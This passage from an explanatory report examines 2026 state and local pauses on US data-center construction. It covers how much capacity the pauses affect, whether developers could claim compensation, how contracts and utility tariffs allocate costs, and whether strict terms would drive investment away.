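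The total depends heavily on how "risk" is defined. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, found 158.6 gigawatts in nine states where the governor or governor-elect had imposed or promised a pause. Another 69.2 gigawatts were in states where the winner of the governor's race wanted new rules but had not backed a pause. Orennia's figure is between the narrower count and the combined total of 227.8 gigawatts.

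Forecasts of actual delays are far smaller. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts that companies will build 121 of the 300 gigawatts they have announced for 2027 to 2030. Only 16 percent of the capacity forecast to go ahead still needs approval, which would be about 19 gigawatts. The report estimates that a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 gigawatts.

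These forecasts are a better guide to AI companies' losses than Orennia's total. The larger total still matters for utilities, because a utility that has started building power lines for a data center can lose money even if nobody was ever going to build the data center.

### The pauses so far

By mid-2026, legislators in at least 14 states had proposed moratoriums on data-center construction, but none had become law, according to ION Analytics. The legislatures of Maine and Vermont passed bills, but their governors vetoed them and override attempts failed. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, supported a moratorium in principle but wanted an exemption for one local project. She did sign a law that bars data centers from certain business incentives (Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*).

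Governors have gone further than legislatures. In July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year pause in state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more, according to the law firm Linklaters. The legislature had passed its own restrictions in June, and that bill was still awaiting her decision in early September, according to *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026).

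Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the halted development at $10 billion. That would pay for less than one gigawatt of data-center capacity, even excluding the cost of chips. Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts to New York's grid, but most of those requests were probably for projects a long way from construction.

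Texas had a shorter pause. In August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking a grid connection and stopped approving large new ones to power up. On September 21 he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers. He lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, and the agency had resumed issuing permits by November 16 (Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium until the legislature passes protections for residents. Oregon has also frozen some air and water permits until July 2027.

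Voters approved dozens of local measures against data centers in November, according to Canary Media's *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* (2026). Democrats who had campaigned on reining in data centers also won many races for Congress and governor.

So far, these restrictions seem to have cost developers relatively little. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen estimated in September that local restrictions covered about 20 gigawatts of projects but delayed only 1.5 gigawatts (*The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, 2026). Most of the other projects already had legal protection or would not need the affected approval until the restriction expired. A developer waiting for a permit also has little money tied up. If it has spent $200 million on land and design, a year's delay costs $16 million in interest at 8 percent, less than 1 percent of the cost of delaying a nearly finished one-gigawatt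 site. But Barkin and colleagues warned that a long freeze in Texas could do much more damage, because they expected the state to provide almost 30 percent of the capacity added nationwide in 2028.

Local governments would lose the tax revenue they expected. The loss would be smaller where they had already given up much of that revenue through tax breaks. Texas, for example, has offered large data centers a 20-year exemption from sales tax on eligible purchases since 2015. A town would be worse off if it had borrowed money for roads or water pipes and planned to repay the debt with a data center's property taxes. Its residents would still owe the debt, much as Texas taxpayers did after Congress cancelled the Super Collider.

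### Could owners claim compensation?

A developer still waiting for a permit would have a weak claim for compensation. American courts rarely treat a restriction on land use as a taking, and a claim is harder to win when the restriction is temporary. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a 32-month moratorium on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. New York's pause is due to last 12 months, and the Texas permit freeze lasted eight weeks.

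Developers that have permits and have started building are in a better position, because many states protect such projects from later rule changes. They could also ask a judge to block the pause, as offshore wind companies did. They might argue that a governor had exceeded her powers or had not justified the order, but those arguments would be harder to make if the legislature had passed the pause as a law.

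A company could seek damages if the government had signed a contract promising to give it permits or tax relief. A general tax exemption usually contains no such promise, so Texas could probably repeal its exemption for future purchases without owing compensation. Foreign owners covered by an investment treaty might also be able to seek compensation under the treaty.

An order to switch off finished data centers would give owners a stronger case for compensation than a construction pause, because they would lose income they were already earning. They would still have to show that the site and chips were worth little for other purposes, which would be difficult if the government banned only the training of new models.

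Lenders and chip suppliers would have fewer grounds to sue. A construction ban does not cancel a loan, so lenders would normally seek repayment from the borrower and hope the borrower won compensation. A supplier could seek compensation from a customer that broke a firm order, but not for sales it had only expected.

### Would a pause excuse customers from paying?

A company that chose to pause would almost certainly still owe its minimum electricity payments, since they are meant for cases where a customer uses less power than planned. If a government ordered the pause, whether the company still owed them would depend on the contract. Many contracts have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents it from doing what it promised. The clause may cover government orders, but it often doesn't excuse a party from paying money it owes.

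Without such a clause, a court might excuse a buyer if an unexpected event destroyed the whole purpose of the contract. A company that signed after New York and Texas announced their pauses would struggle to argue that it could not have expected another.

Who pays also depends on whether the seller can still deliver. If a government shuts a data center, the utility can still supply electricity, so it has a good case for payment. But the data center's owner can no longer supply computing, so its customers could probably stop paying unless they had agreed to a dry-hole clause. A specialist owner could therefore lose all its revenue while still owing the utility. If the government banned only training, the owner could still offer the computers for other work, so an AI company that no longer needed them might still have to pay.

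Washington's utilities escaped their contracts because state law had never authorized them to sign them. Private technology companies are unlikely to have that defense. They could instead ask a state commission to relax the tariff during a government-ordered pause. If the commission agreed, the utility's other customers or its shareholders would cover the missing payments.

### Do strict terms drive investment away?

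Woods argues that governments should settle now who will pay for transmission lines if AI demand is lower than expected. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel (2026), which represents household customers, supported AEP Ohio's tariff for a similar reason. So did the Ohio Energy Group, which represents large industrial customers (Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio's Landmark Data Center Tariff*). Without the tariff, factories would have been among those paying for lines that data centers left unused.

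Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the settlement. The Consumers' Counsel says their alternative would have moved more of the cost onto household bills. The usual argument against strict terms is that companies can build in another state, taking jobs and tax payments with them. Data centers are easier to place elsewhere than most industries, so a state that demands much more than its neighbors could lose some data centers.

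But the terms in the earlier example look too small to drive away a serious project. A one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, so a 500-megawatt site costs about $4.25 billion. The minimum payment of $51 million is 1.2 percent of that, and tripling it would still leave it below 4 percent. Barkin and colleagues likewise worry much less about conditions than about pauses, because a developer can pay to meet a condition but cannot build without a permit.

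Strict terms matter more to a developer that applies for power at five sites but intends to build at one. Rystad Energy expects long-term financial commitments to have a greater lasting effect on such speculative projects than temporary moratoriums. If these projects were dropped, the utility would no longer plan lines for them, which could help the state's other customers. A small company with a real project but little cash is a harder case, because it might be unable to provide the collateral, and yet it is also the kind of customer most likely to leave the utility with an unpaid bill.
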